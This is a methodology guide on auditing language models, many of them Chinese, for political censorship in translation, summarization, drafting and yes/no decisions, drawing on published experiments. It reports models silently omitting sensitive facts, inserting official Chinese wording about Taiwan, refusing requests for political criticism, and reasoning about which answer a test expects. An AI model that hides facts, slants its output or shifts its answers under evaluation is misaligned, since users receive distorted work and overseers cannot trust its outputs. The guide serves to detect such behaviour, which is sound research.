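For Bing, x was 0, so the output language made no difference, and r was 9, so nine forbidden phrases got through. Bing was therefore checking only the input. A user in China could use it to translate some English phrases into Chinese, but it would have refused to translate the Chinese back into English. For Tencent, x was 770 and r was 0, so it applied the same rules to the output as to the input.

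### Adapting the method to a language model

An open-weight model running on the auditor's own computer has no company filter or keyword list to discover. The auditor also doesn't have to wait for a remote server or stay within a request limit.

Ending each text with a string of digits is still useful. Testers usually limit how much a model can write. For example, *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026), which deals with short posts, describes a limit of 512 tokens, or pieces of words. The same limit would cut off the end of a translated news article. If the digits are missing, the auditor should check for a cut-off before suspecting censorship.

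A model's output also varies, which is a harder problem. Under normal settings, the program picks each word partly at random, so a model may translate a sentence completely once and leave it out the next time. If it leaves out a particular sentence in 30 percent of runs, an auditor who runs the translation once has a 70 percent chance of missing the omission. With five runs, the chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, and with 20 runs it falls below 0.1 percent. The auditor therefore needs to translate each item many times and record how often each fact goes missing. Making the program always choose the most likely word removes most of the variation, but it produces only one of the translations that users might get.

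This variation also makes triggers harder to isolate. CABS needs a yes or no after each cut, and an early wrong answer misdirects the rest of the search. With a model, the auditor has to compare two omission rates at every step, which takes many more runs. Cutting also changes the context, which can matter even with simple filters. *Paper summary*, a forum post about a 2021 study of the Chinese email service QQMail, reports that the service blocked messages containing both "Xi Jinping" and "restore monarchy", but not if they also contained "group messaging machine".

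Replacing a suspect passage is probably safer than cutting it. The auditor substitutes a harmless passage of the same length and checks whether the omission rate falls. The auditor then inserts the suspect passage into an unrelated text and checks whether the rate rises there. If both happen, the passage is very likely the trigger.

Auditors can also adapt the test of input and output filters to translation, since a model might have trouble when Chinese is the source language or when it has to write in Chinese. They should at least test both Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese translation. Adding a third language makes it easier to tell whether the source or the target is the problem. Auditors can vary only the source language by comparing Chinese-to-French with English-to-French translation, and only the target by comparing French-to-Chinese with French-to-English.

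Translation direction can matter even when state censorship is not involved. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic and other languages, reports that one older American model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" from English into Polish, but the same sentence triggered its content filter when the target was Czech.

### Finding missing sentences

Online services removed whole lines, which are easy to count. A language model may merge two sentences, split one or change their order, so the auditor needs to match each source sentence to its translation, a process called sentence alignment.

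Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr (2023), in *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?*, developed such a method to find cuts in the Chinese editions of foreign books. They used Google's translation software to turn the Chinese text back into English, a step known as back-translation, so that they could compare it with the original. Another model then converted each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is:

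cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The program paired the paragraphs to make the total similarity as high as possible, using each paragraph at most once and rejecting pairs below a minimum similarity. It then did the same with the sentences inside each pair of paragraphs. A sentence with no match might have been cut, and one with a weak match might have been altered, so a person checked the suspicious ones.

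Here is how this might work for a three-sentence news item that a model has translated as two sentences. The similarities are invented.

| Source sentence | "Chengdu police detained a labour lawyer." | "Her family has had no news of her." |
|---|---|---|
| Police in Chengdu detained a labour lawyer on Tuesday. | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| She had delivered a petition with 3,000 signatures. | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Her family has not heard from her since. | 0.31 | 0.89 |

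The first and third sentences have clear matches, but the second has none, so the program flags the petition as missing. It would probably not detect that "on Tuesday" is also missing, because the rest of that sentence still matches closely.

Streisand and colleagues tried the method on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. They counted 31 cut sentences, including five whole paragraphs. Fourteen of the sentences were about Gao Xingjian, who won the 2000 Nobel Prize in Literature. Six were about the Cultural Revolution, four about the Tiananmen massacre and one about the censorship of books. People made these cuts, so the test shows that alignment can find political omissions but not that any model makes them. The test also covered only one chapter, and the researchers don't report how many of the program's warnings were false.

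They do describe one kind of false alarm. If a translator turns "wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" into two sentences, the program matches the first and reports the second as missing. They suggest joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity rises. This matters in an audit because a model may split long sentences more often in legal or political texts than in the controls.

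*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) measures unmatched sentences as the share of alignments in which one side is empty. An auditor could calculate this share for the sensitive texts and the controls. It also includes sentences that the model added, which are better counted separately.

Before relying on any of these tools, an auditor should find out how many omissions they miss. The auditor can delete sentences from good translations and count how many of the deletions the tool finds, or use translations in which people have already marked the errors. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) describes a collection of such marked translations, based on outputs from a 2024 translation competition. The study uses it to evaluate word alignment, which matches individual words and so has a better chance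 of catching a missing phrase.

### Names, numbers and who did what

Politically important changes can be very small. "Soldiers shot 11 demonstrators near the bridge" might become "Eleven people died near the bridge". A sentence-matching program would probably accept this translation because it keeps the place, the number and the deaths, even though it omits the soldiers.

Before running the model, the auditor should list the facts in each source text: names, numbers, dates, negations, and who did what to whom. Software can check most numbers if it handles Chinese units such as 万, which means 10,000. Checking names requires a list of acceptable spellings. The auditor should also record anything the translation adds, including official place names that the source doesn't use.

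One way to test whether a translation preserves the agents of verbs is to give someone only the translation and ask a narrow question, such as "Who shot the demonstrators?" If the source names the soldiers and the reader of the translation can't tell, the model has lost the agent. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, could answer such questions on a larger scale, with a bilingual person checking a sample. The judge should work on short passages because, according to *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), models find significantly fewer errors when they assess a whole document at once than when they assess it piece by piece.

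Back-translation helps auditors who can't read the target language, but it adds a second source of error. A fluent back-translator might guess at a missing subject and write "soldiers" where the translation doesn't say who acted. If the auditor uses Baidu or Youdao, the service might delete the sentences being tested. A bilingual reader should confirm any loss that appears only in the back-translation.

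### Ordinary errors that look like censorship

Translation models omit material from all sorts of texts. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined English translations by several American models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Omission or truncation was the most common type of major error. Errors by xAI's Grok 4.3 included 48 omissions or truncations, 13 errors involving negation and 10 in which the wrong person performed an action. In a translated news story about a protest, any of these errors could easily be mistaken for censorship.

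Longer inputs make omissions more likely. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports that language models often leave out substantial content when the input exceeds about 4,000 tokens. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that translations of the ten longest documents in its test were clearly too short when a model translated each document in one go. Translating in segments reduced this problem. This is another reason to match the controls for length.

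Suppose a model translating a long report drops the eighth paragraph, which describes detentions in Xinjiang. The auditor can swap the second and eighth paragraphs and run the translation again. If the model still drops the eighth paragraph, the cause is probably position or length. If it drops the Xinjiang paragraph in its new position, the content is the more likely cause. The auditor can also translate the paragraph alone, but still needs a matched control, such as a paragraph about detentions in another country.

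Models can also refuse to translate text for reasons other than state-aligned censorship. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that Llama 3, which Meta had trained to avoid harmful content, refused to translate some toxic text. A version with additional training for translation refused less often in every language tested. A model might refuse to translate a former prisoner's description of torture because the content seems harmful, so the matched account has to be equally graphic. The difference between the two Llama versions also suggests that a developer's chat model is a poor guide to how its translation model behaves.

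Translation quality may differ consistently between political groups without censorship. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared translations of speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the large parties of left and right better than those by outsiders such as the Nordic Green Left and members without a group. The original language also affected quality, but it didn't explain the difference between parties. No state had asked for this result. One possible reason is that the training data contained more text resembling the large parties' speeches.

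An audit of a Chinese model could similarly find that it translates official statements fluently and dissidents' essays clumsily. The four-cell comparison, with essays by critics of other governments as controls, would help show whether the dissidents' essays are simply harder to translate.

### Tests of open-weight models so far

Very few people seem to have audited an open-weight model for censorship in translation. Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate sensitive articles into English, then had R1 translate the English versions, and saw no censorship in R1's translations.

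*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested eight models, four of them Chinese, by asking them to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". Across 15,680 responses, the models seldom refused. GPT-5 and Claude asked for clarification most often, while the Chinese models were more likely to pick a language. The most common choice was Russian, and none of the models defaulted to its developer's own language. The study shows that a single political word can influence a translation task. However, it measured which language the models chose, not whether they left anything out, and the recipes contained nothing to censor.

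No published study appears to have looked for political omissions by models built specially for translation. Tencent released one such model in three sizes in May 2026, according to the download page for one of them, Tencent's *Hy-MT2-7B* (2026). Ordinary quality benchmarks may not reveal these omissions. The benchmark for Chinese social media includes instructions for a model to flag politically sensitive texts and anything doubtful. If the flagged texts are then dropped, the benchmark can't show how a model translates them.

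Auditors should start with the developer's recommended instructions, since many users will copy them, but these can differ between language pairs. *HY-MT1.5-1.8B* (2025), the page for an earlier Tencent model, recommends an instruction in Chinese for translations to or from Chinese and one in English for all other pairs. A difference between Chinese-to-French and English-to-French translations could then come from the instruction instead of the source text, so auditors should test both pairs with both instructions.

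Much of the test material already exists, because Ruo and colleagues published every rule they found, including those from Tencent's translation website. An auditor could write a natural sentence around each of Tencent's rules, add matched controls and run them through Hy-MT2. The rules date from 2023, so the auditor would have to add newer names and events by hand. If the model translated the sensitive sentences as fully as the controls, that would suggest Tencent had kept this censorship in its website's filter and out of the published weights.

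## Testing summarization

A 100-word summary of a 2,000-word article has to leave out most of it, so a missing fact is not evidence of censorship, however sensitive the fact. The auditor has to find out whether the model drops politically sensitive facts more often than other facts that matter just as much to the article. Sentence alignment can find gaps in a translation, where leaving out a sentence is a mistake, but it doesn't help much here because most source sentences have no counterpart even in a good summary.

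### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

The main evidence on Chinese models comes from a short experiment in *R1dacted*. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and the 1,965 deleted articles from the China Digital Times archive, which GPT-4o had first translated from Chinese into English. They asked R1 to summarize the documents and, in a separate experiment, to translate them into another language. They saw no evidence of censorship in either task.

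In conversation, by contrast, R1 censored nearly all direct questions on most of the sensitive subjects. The researchers conclude that direct questions are more likely to trigger R1's censorship than instructions to process a text. This may be because DeepSeek used mostly questions to train R1 on what to avoid, though that is a guess.

Finding no cases doesn't prove that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. If R1 censored a share p of such documents, the chance of seeing no censorship in n documents would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

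p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one task, n is 1,965 + 55 = 2,020, so p is about 0.15 percent, or one document in 675. If R1 had censored documents at a higher rate than that, the researchers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of censorship.

Naseh and colleagues report no counts for this experiment, so the calculation assumes that they ran all 2,020 documents and recognised every case. If their method caught only half of all cases, the upper limit would double to 0.3 percent. The Wikipedia pages contribute very little, since 55 clean results alone would give an upper limit of 5.3 percent.

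### What the experiment could have missed

Naseh and colleagues don't say how they checked the summaries for censorship, what instructions they gave R1, how long the summaries were supposed to be or which language R1 translated into. Elsewhere in the paper, they mostly look for open refusals and formulaic praise of China. In some other experiments, they had GPT-4.1 classify the answers and told it to count partial answers and factual errors as uncensored.

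If the experiment used the same rule, a summary that left out every mention of police violence would have passed as long as it said something about the article. The experiment is therefore good evidence that R1 rarely refuses to summarize sensitive texts in English or replaces the summary with slogans, but it provides little or no evidence about what R1 omits from the summaries it does write.

A model can omit a lot while refusing very little. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) prompted DeepSeek about 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12, yet they found substantial evidence that its answers left out sensitive content that appeared in its reasoning. However, DeepSeek was answering prompts about the topics, not summarizing a supplied text.

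The experiment also didn't test R1 on Chinese text. GPT-4o translated the passages into English first and might have softened some of them. People who use Chinese models to summarize Chinese news would normally skip the translation.

Finally, R1 dates from January 2025, and its results may not apply to other models, even DeepSeek's own. On the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, DeepSeek's V3 gave a slogan or a refusal only 13.4 percent of the time. Newer models may also censor in ways that are harder to notice. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused political questions and often endorsed official positions instead. No one appears to have repeated the summarization experiment on these models.

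### Listing and rating the facts

As with translation, the auditor starts by listing the facts in each source text, but for summaries the auditor must also rate each fact's importance. In an invented example, the auditor lists five facts from an article about a fire at a battery plant in Hunan, and the model's summary reads, "A fire at a battery plant in Hunan killed nine workers. The owner has promised to compensate the families."

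| Fact in the invented article | Type | Importance (1 to 5) | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire killed nine workers | Control | 5 | Yes |
| The owner will compensate the families | Control | 4 | Yes |
| Police detained two relatives who asked for a list of the dead | Sensitive | 4 | No |
| Local officials had ignored a safety warning in January | Sensitive | 4 | No |
| The plant opened in 2019 | Control | 1 | No |

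The summary is accurate and reads well, and nothing in it suggests that anything is missing. But it is very weak evidence of censorship. If the summary had room for only one of the three facts rated 4, a random choice would include the compensation a third of the time. The auditor therefore needs many articles, and several summaries of each because the model's output varies.

A language model can draft the list of facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes instructions for a model to extract politically sensitive claims about China. Each claim must make sense alone, compound statements must be split into separate facts, and the model may not add anything that isn't in the material. The same rules work for testing summaries, but the auditor also needs the harmless facts from each article. The audited model shouldn't draft the list, because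 it might omit the same facts it omits from its summaries. Whichever model drafts the list, a person should check it against the article.

The people who rate importance should see only the article, its facts and a description of the summary's intended reader. They shouldn't know which models the auditor is testing or see any of the summaries. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) derives the facts a summary should contain from a description of the reader's role, field and information needs. An insurance analyst might care more about the compensation than the detentions, while a labour rights group would probably care more about the detentions. The auditor should give the model the same description the raters see.

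Even experts disagree about how well a summary covers the main points. *ARC* (2025) describes a set of 90 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had scored on how well they covered the main arguments. The experts' agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Rating political importance is unlikely to be easier. Raters who follow Chinese human rights closely may give every detention a 5, which would make an ordinary omission look worse than it is. It helps to use several raters with different backgrounds and check whether the result holds with each rater's scores.

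An auditor could avoid ratings by treating a fact as important if most models include it in their summaries. Noels and colleagues did something similar with their 80 percent threshold. This takes less work, but if most of the models are Chinese and those models all omit the detentions, the auditor will count the detentions as unimportant.

### Scoring the summaries

*ARC* uses a language model to judge whether a summary supports each fact and, if not, whether the summary omits the fact or gets it wrong. An audit for censorship needs another category for softened facts, such as "two relatives spoke to police" in place of the detentions. The auditor should also decide in advance how to score vague phrases like "tensions followed the fire". An LLM judge can do most of the scoring, but people should check a sample, particularly of the sensitive facts, because the judge may have political tendencies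 too.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) uses another method, which may work better for vague summaries. It changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed and calculates how much the summary's probability changes. For example, the auditor could change "Police detained two relatives" to "Police thanked two relatives". If "tensions followed the fire" is equally probable with either version, the phrase probably doesn't reflect the detentions. The method averages the effect over several changes to the same fact. It requires the model's probabilities, which open weights provide. It doesn't show why a fact had little influence on the summary, so the auditor still needs control facts.

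Tests for softened wording also need controls, because a summarizer that makes everything calmer will also tone down police violence. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of the summarizers built into Google Chrome and a Microsoft browser, found that they made the news less negative as well as less politically biased. The auditor can check for general softening with equally grim but non-political facts, such as injuries in a train crash.

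Suppose the auditor has scored 400 sensitive and 400 control facts. The raters judged 100 of the sensitive facts important and 300 minor, and 300 of the control facts important and 100 minor. The table gives the share of facts that each model omitted or softened.

| Invented figures | Sensitive facts | Control facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model, important facts | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
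| Reference model, important facts | 22% | 20% | 2 points |
| Audited model, minor facts | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Reference model, minor facts | 71% | 70% | 1 point |

The difference-in-differences is 20 − 2 = 18 points for important facts and 5 − 1 = 4 points for minor ones. The audited model therefore omits important facts about sensitive topics far more often than its summaries of non-sensitive texts or the reference model's summaries would lead us to expect.

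Ignoring the importance of each fact would have exaggerated the problem. The audited model lost 66 percent of the sensitive facts and 32.5 percent of the control facts, a gap of about 34 points. But 25 of those points would have appeared even if it had lost sensitive and control facts of equal importance at the same rate, because most of the sensitive facts were minor. Comparison with the reference model helps correct for this, but only if importance affects both models in the same way.

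Control facts from the same article keep the rest of the text identical, but they can't show whether the model avoids detentions in general, so the auditor also needs mirror articles set in another country. Mirror articles are an imperfect control because a model's political alignment can also affect what it writes about other countries. For CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics such as human rights or press freedom, Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about.

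If summaries work the same way, the model might also omit the detentions from an article about Toulouse. Subtracting the omission rate for such mirror articles would then hide part of the censorship. Testing both mirror articles and non-political articles would reveal the problem, because the audited model would do worse on the mirror articles than on the non-political ones, and the reference model would not.

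### Length and position

The length of the summary determines how much an audit can detect. A one-sentence summary omits nearly every fact and a very long one includes nearly every fact, so neither will show much difference between sensitive and control facts. A difference is easiest to detect at a length where the model keeps roughly half of the control facts. Testing a shorter and a longer summary is also useful. If a summary has room for the plant's opening date but still omits the detentions, lack of space does not explain the omission.

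The auditor should set a word limit and check the length of each summary, since models often ignore such limits. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries were fluent but had low coverage in some tests. They were often shorter and more general, with fewer of the details the researchers were looking for. In the study of political figures by Noels and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude was among the models with the highest omission rates, but it also gave shorter answers on average. An auditor who compared omission rates without considering length might accuse Claude of censorship.

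Models also tend to favour the beginning of a text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with each section of their source, using a similarity score of up to 1. The average scores were 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. In news material, between 4.0 and 6.1 percent of summaries clearly favoured the beginning over the middle. The differences are small, but a similarity score for a whole section is too crude to show whether a particular fact is missing.

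A fact's position in an article matters in an audit because journalists often put sensitive background near the end. A report on a new railway in Xinjiang might mention the detention camps only in its last paragraph. Reordering paragraphs works here as it does for translation, as long as the control paragraphs move too and the article still reads naturally. Testing each fact once near the beginning, once in the middle and once near the end removes most of the effect of position from the averages.

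### Language

No one seems to have measured how the language of a text affects political omissions in summaries, but studies of direct questions suggest the effect could be large. On the ten most affected topics in the CEIAS experiment, the share of answers in which Chinese content substantially displaced the subject rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. The share rose from 8 to 62 percent for GLM-5 but stayed at roughly 14 percent for Qwen 3.5.

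The CEIAS researcher asked each question only once per language, had Claude score the answers and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts. A host might have added its own instructions, so the figures may not reflect the weights alone. Even so, an auditor who tested GLM-5 only in English would have missed most of its insertions.

Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than when asked in English, although the difference was much larger for Chinese models. The reference model therefore has to summarize in Chinese too. Otherwise, auditors would attribute an effect of the language to the audited model.

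Auditors can vary the language of both the article and the summary, which gives four combinations of Chinese and English. If the model omits more sensitive facts when it writes in Chinese, whatever the language of the article, the output language is the likely cause. Auditors can use the same fact list and importance ratings for all four combinations if people translate the articles or check the translations.

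### Several documents that disagree

Users often ask a model to combine several reports. This gives the model more freedom, because it has to select which version of a disputed event to include. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarized sets of news articles drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources and presented in random order. Centrist content made up a third of the input but only 4 to 22 percent of the output.

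The smaller Qwen2.5 models produced the most left-leaning output, at 44 to 54 percent, while two of Google's Gemma 3 models produced 62.5 and 65.6 percent right-leaning output. These results, which don't resemble state censorship, show that summaries of balanced sources are often unbalanced for other reasons, so an auditor can't treat equal coverage as the normal result.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used single articles instead. Four models wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets, and the researchers measured how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The models differed significantly, and the better summaries tended to resemble the left-leaning coverage more. An auditor could make the same comparison with coverage from Chinese state media and foreign news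 agencies. But similarity to an outlet's coverage partly reflects writing style, so counting facts is a more direct test.

When sources conflict, each version of a fact needs its own entry. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses this rule for contradictory background texts. If a state newspaper reports two deaths at a protest and a human rights group reports 14, a good summary would give both figures and attribute each to its source. The auditor should record whether the summary includes both, only the official figure, only the other figure or neither, and whether it names the sources.

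A model that gives only the official figure might be treating newspapers as more reliable than campaign groups. To check, the auditor can swap the sources, so that the newspaper reports 14 deaths and the human rights group reports two. If the model then gives 14, it is following the newspaper. If it still gives two, it may be selecting the lower number regardless of who reports it. As a control, the auditor could use a dispute between a mining company's newspaper and a trade union over deaths at a mine in Chile. The auditor also has to vary the order of the documents, for the same reason as the order of paragraphs.

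### Summaries of search results

AI search tools find and summarize web pages, and censorship can affect both steps. According to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), audits of these tools have mostly examined which sources they select, whether their claims are accurate, how they cite sources and what users see. The paper also cites research in which both model-written and reference summaries of users' posts under-represented some perspectives in the originals, so reference summaries are not a neutral standard.

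In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) report March 2025 tests of five Chinese chat services with web search switched on. They sent each service 80 potentially sensitive queries in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each one five times. Apart from queries it blocked at once, DeepSeek answered 88.3 percent when it skipped the search but only 22.4 percent when it completed one. Kimi's figures were 90.9 and 67 percent. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu's service sometimes sent the search results to the user's computer and then blocked the answer before writing any of it.

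The searches may not have caused the blocks, because DeepSeek completed a search only 15 percent of the time and may have searched mainly for more sensitive or recent subjects. The blocks came from the companies' filters, not from the weights. The researchers also didn't measure what the completed answers omitted.

To test the weights, an auditor can save the pages that a search tool returns and give the same pages to the open-weight model and a reference model, both running without a company filter. Differences between the summaries then can't come from the choice of pages. The auditor can examine that choice separately by running the same queries through several search engines and comparing which facts appear in the results. If a Chinese search engine returns no page that mentions the detentions, even a model with no political tuning will leave them out of its summary.

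## Testing drafting, labelling, decisions and image description

An auditor can compare a translation or summary with its source text. When a model drafts a letter, picks a label or describes a photograph, there is often no source text, so the auditor has to write down before the test what an acceptable output would contain. Additions matter as much as omissions in these tasks, because a model that writes freely can insert an official phrase nobody asked for.

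### Official wording in routine drafts

Most of the tests in Ozerov's study, published for the evaluation company Vals AI in October 2026, used political questions, but some asked for work that touched on politics only in passing. In some of these tasks, models including OpenAI's latest image model added official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Such wording can easily end up in a user's finished work if nobody reviews the output.

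OpenAI is an American company, so its model probably picked up the term from its training text. An official phrase in a draft is state-aligned whatever its origin, but it doesn't prove that anyone tuned the model to use it.

The CEIAS experiment gives a better idea of how easily Taiwan triggers such wording, although it included no drafting tasks. Four Chinese models answered the same questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from food and geography to political opposition and surveillance. They gave 5,760 answers about the 36 countries and 160 about Taiwan. Scores ran from 0, for an answer that stayed on the subject, to 3, for one that barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

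All four models gave uncensored answers to questions about food, geography and education in the other countries. For Taiwan, 81 percent of all answers showed substantial censorship. When the researcher asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen 3.5 began its answer with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

Qwen otherwise looked like one of the less affected models, with a rate of about 14 percent on the ten worst topics in English. Most of that average came from one topic, each country's policy on Taiwan, where its rate was 86 percent, so an audit that left out Taiwan would have found few problems. Qwen failed 39 of 40 questions on Taiwan itself.

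To test drafting, the auditor can request everyday documents that mention Taiwan but don't concern its status, such as a hotel description, a delivery policy or a list of conference speakers. The scorer records whether the draft adds a statement about Taiwan's status or changes a name that the instructions supplied. The auditor should also run the same requests for an undisputed place, such as Sri Lanka, and for a disputed place that China doesn't claim, such as Kosovo. If the model also adds a political note about Kosovo, it may be cautious about disputed territories in general.

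The most common false alarm is a place name taken from a standard. ISO 3166-1, the international list of country codes that many websites use for their menus, lists Taiwan as "Taiwan (Province of China)". In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) mentions ISO naming as a possible cause of bias in models' answers. A model that writes this name in a country menu may be copying the list. The auditor can check the menu's entry for the Falkland Islands, to which the standard adds "Malvinas". If the entry includes both names, the model is probably following ISO. This explanation is much weaker when the model uses the ISO name for Taiwan in a hotel description.

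Searching for forbidden phrases also causes false alarms. The benchmark by Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, automatically fails any answer containing phrases such as "province of China". *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) later applied that benchmark's list and a related one to 1,152 answers from open-weight models, and exactly half failed at least one list.

The phrase lists worked well for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as 206 of its 211 failed answers stated Beijing's position as fact. But 64 of the 89 failed answers from Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, did not. Many attributed the claim to the Chinese government, and some failed because they denied it, as in "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China". A phrase list is useful for finding passages to check, but someone then has to decide whether the draft asserts, attributes or rejects the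 claim.

### Which side a draft takes

A draft can favour a government without using any official phrases. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured this with requests for writing help. They grouped 13,374 American and Chinese news articles by subject and selected 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States. They framed each issue in three ways and inserted each version into 100 templates, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". They did this in English and Chinese, which produced 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

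Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each draft on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. The researchers chose Gemini because its labels best matched 500 human labels. For the issues about China, the table merges the two favourable categories into one and the two critical categories into another.

| Model | Favourable, English | Favourable, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
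|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

DeepSeek wrote critical drafts in English about as often as GPT-4o-mini, so an English-only audit would have found little difference between the two. All four models were more favourable in Chinese. DeepSeek's share of favourable drafts rose by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for Llama and 20.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference-in-differences is therefore 11.8 points when measured against Llama but only 1.8 against GPT-4o-mini.

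The scale measures the attitude towards the issue in the prompt, which isn't always the attitude towards a country. For example, one issue in the American half of the set is closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a draft that welcomes those ties isn't pro-American. Before scoring, the auditor should mark which answer the government in question would prefer on each issue.

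Stance alone also can't show whether the model left facts out. A more direct test would give the model ten facts for a briefing note, some of them sensitive, and ask it to use them all. The auditor can then count omissions and softened wording, as when testing summaries, using a matching set of facts about another country as the control.

Requests for openly critical drafts need a different control, because companies outside China also restrict them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American (Fortune, 2026). It used identical prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Saudi Arabia, and five freer ones, including Taiwan and Chile. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about the restrictive countries and 14 percent about the freer ones.

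A model that will criticise Chile's government but not China's may be avoiding criticism wherever the law punishes it. Saudi Arabia or Thailand would be a more informative comparison. If the model readily criticises their governments but still refuses to criticise China's, general caution about restrictive countries is unlikely to be the reason.

The software that runs the model can also change the result. Ozerov asked political questions with and without a harness, the program that gives a model the tools and instructions to work as an agent. In two harnesses for coding agents, Chinese models typically refused less, endorsed fewer official positions and showed less "pro-China lean" than they did without a harness.

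This lean covers agreement with official positions, descriptions of the Chinese government that are positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, and support for government authority as a principle. It is broader than censorship, because an accurate and complete answer could still count as showing it. The harness result concerns answers to political questions, so it is not evidence about the quality of the agents' code. Drafting tests should be run in the same software that the organisation's staff will use.

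### Why a forced yes or no can differ from free text

In free text, a model can explain that Beijing claims Taiwan and that a separate government runs it. If the instructions allow only "yes" or "no", the model has to pick one word, and a small difference in probability can decide which. Ozerov found that forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results, sometimes substantially. The models also reasoned much more often about which answer they were expected to give in the test.

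A model may also lean towards yes or no whatever the statement. In Traditional Chinese, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt gave "yes" a probability of only 0.06 for the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, and only 0.12 for the statement that it is not. The first result alone would suggest that the model clearly rejects Beijing's position, while the second alone would suggest that it accepts it.

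Ko therefore used pairs of opposing statements and subtracted one probability from the other:

d = P(yes to the statement that fits Taiwan's position) − P(yes to the statement that fits Beijing's)

The result is 1 if the model fully accepts Taiwan's position and rejects Beijing's, and −1 if it does the reverse. Here it is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06, so the model barely distinguished the two. The subtraction removes most of the effect of a general tendency to say yes or no. Ko also asked about each statement in three phrasings, which is sensible because small changes in wording matter. In Traditional Chinese, Bolt gave "yes" a probability of 0.42 when asked "Is Taiwan part of the PRC?" but only 0.06 when asked "Does Taiwan belong to the PRC?"

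### Decisions that change with the script

Some companies now sort documents with decision models, which return probabilities instead of generating text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), a study of several of these models, attributes this to their lower cost and faster results. One such model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, takes a description of a situation and a statement about it, and returns the probability that the statement is true (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026). Ozerov found that Jev and other decision models assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

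Their answers can also depend on whether the Chinese is written in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, or Traditional ones, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Software can convert one into the other without changing the words. Ko summarises an October 2026 study by Hsiao in which this conversion alone moved commercial decision models towards Beijing's position.

Ko repeated the test on open-weight language models, using 16 pairs of statements about Taiwan's status, 14 of them from Hsiao. Ko also wrote three similar pairs about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea as controls. The table gives the average value of d.

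| Model and subject | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, Taiwan | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, controls | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
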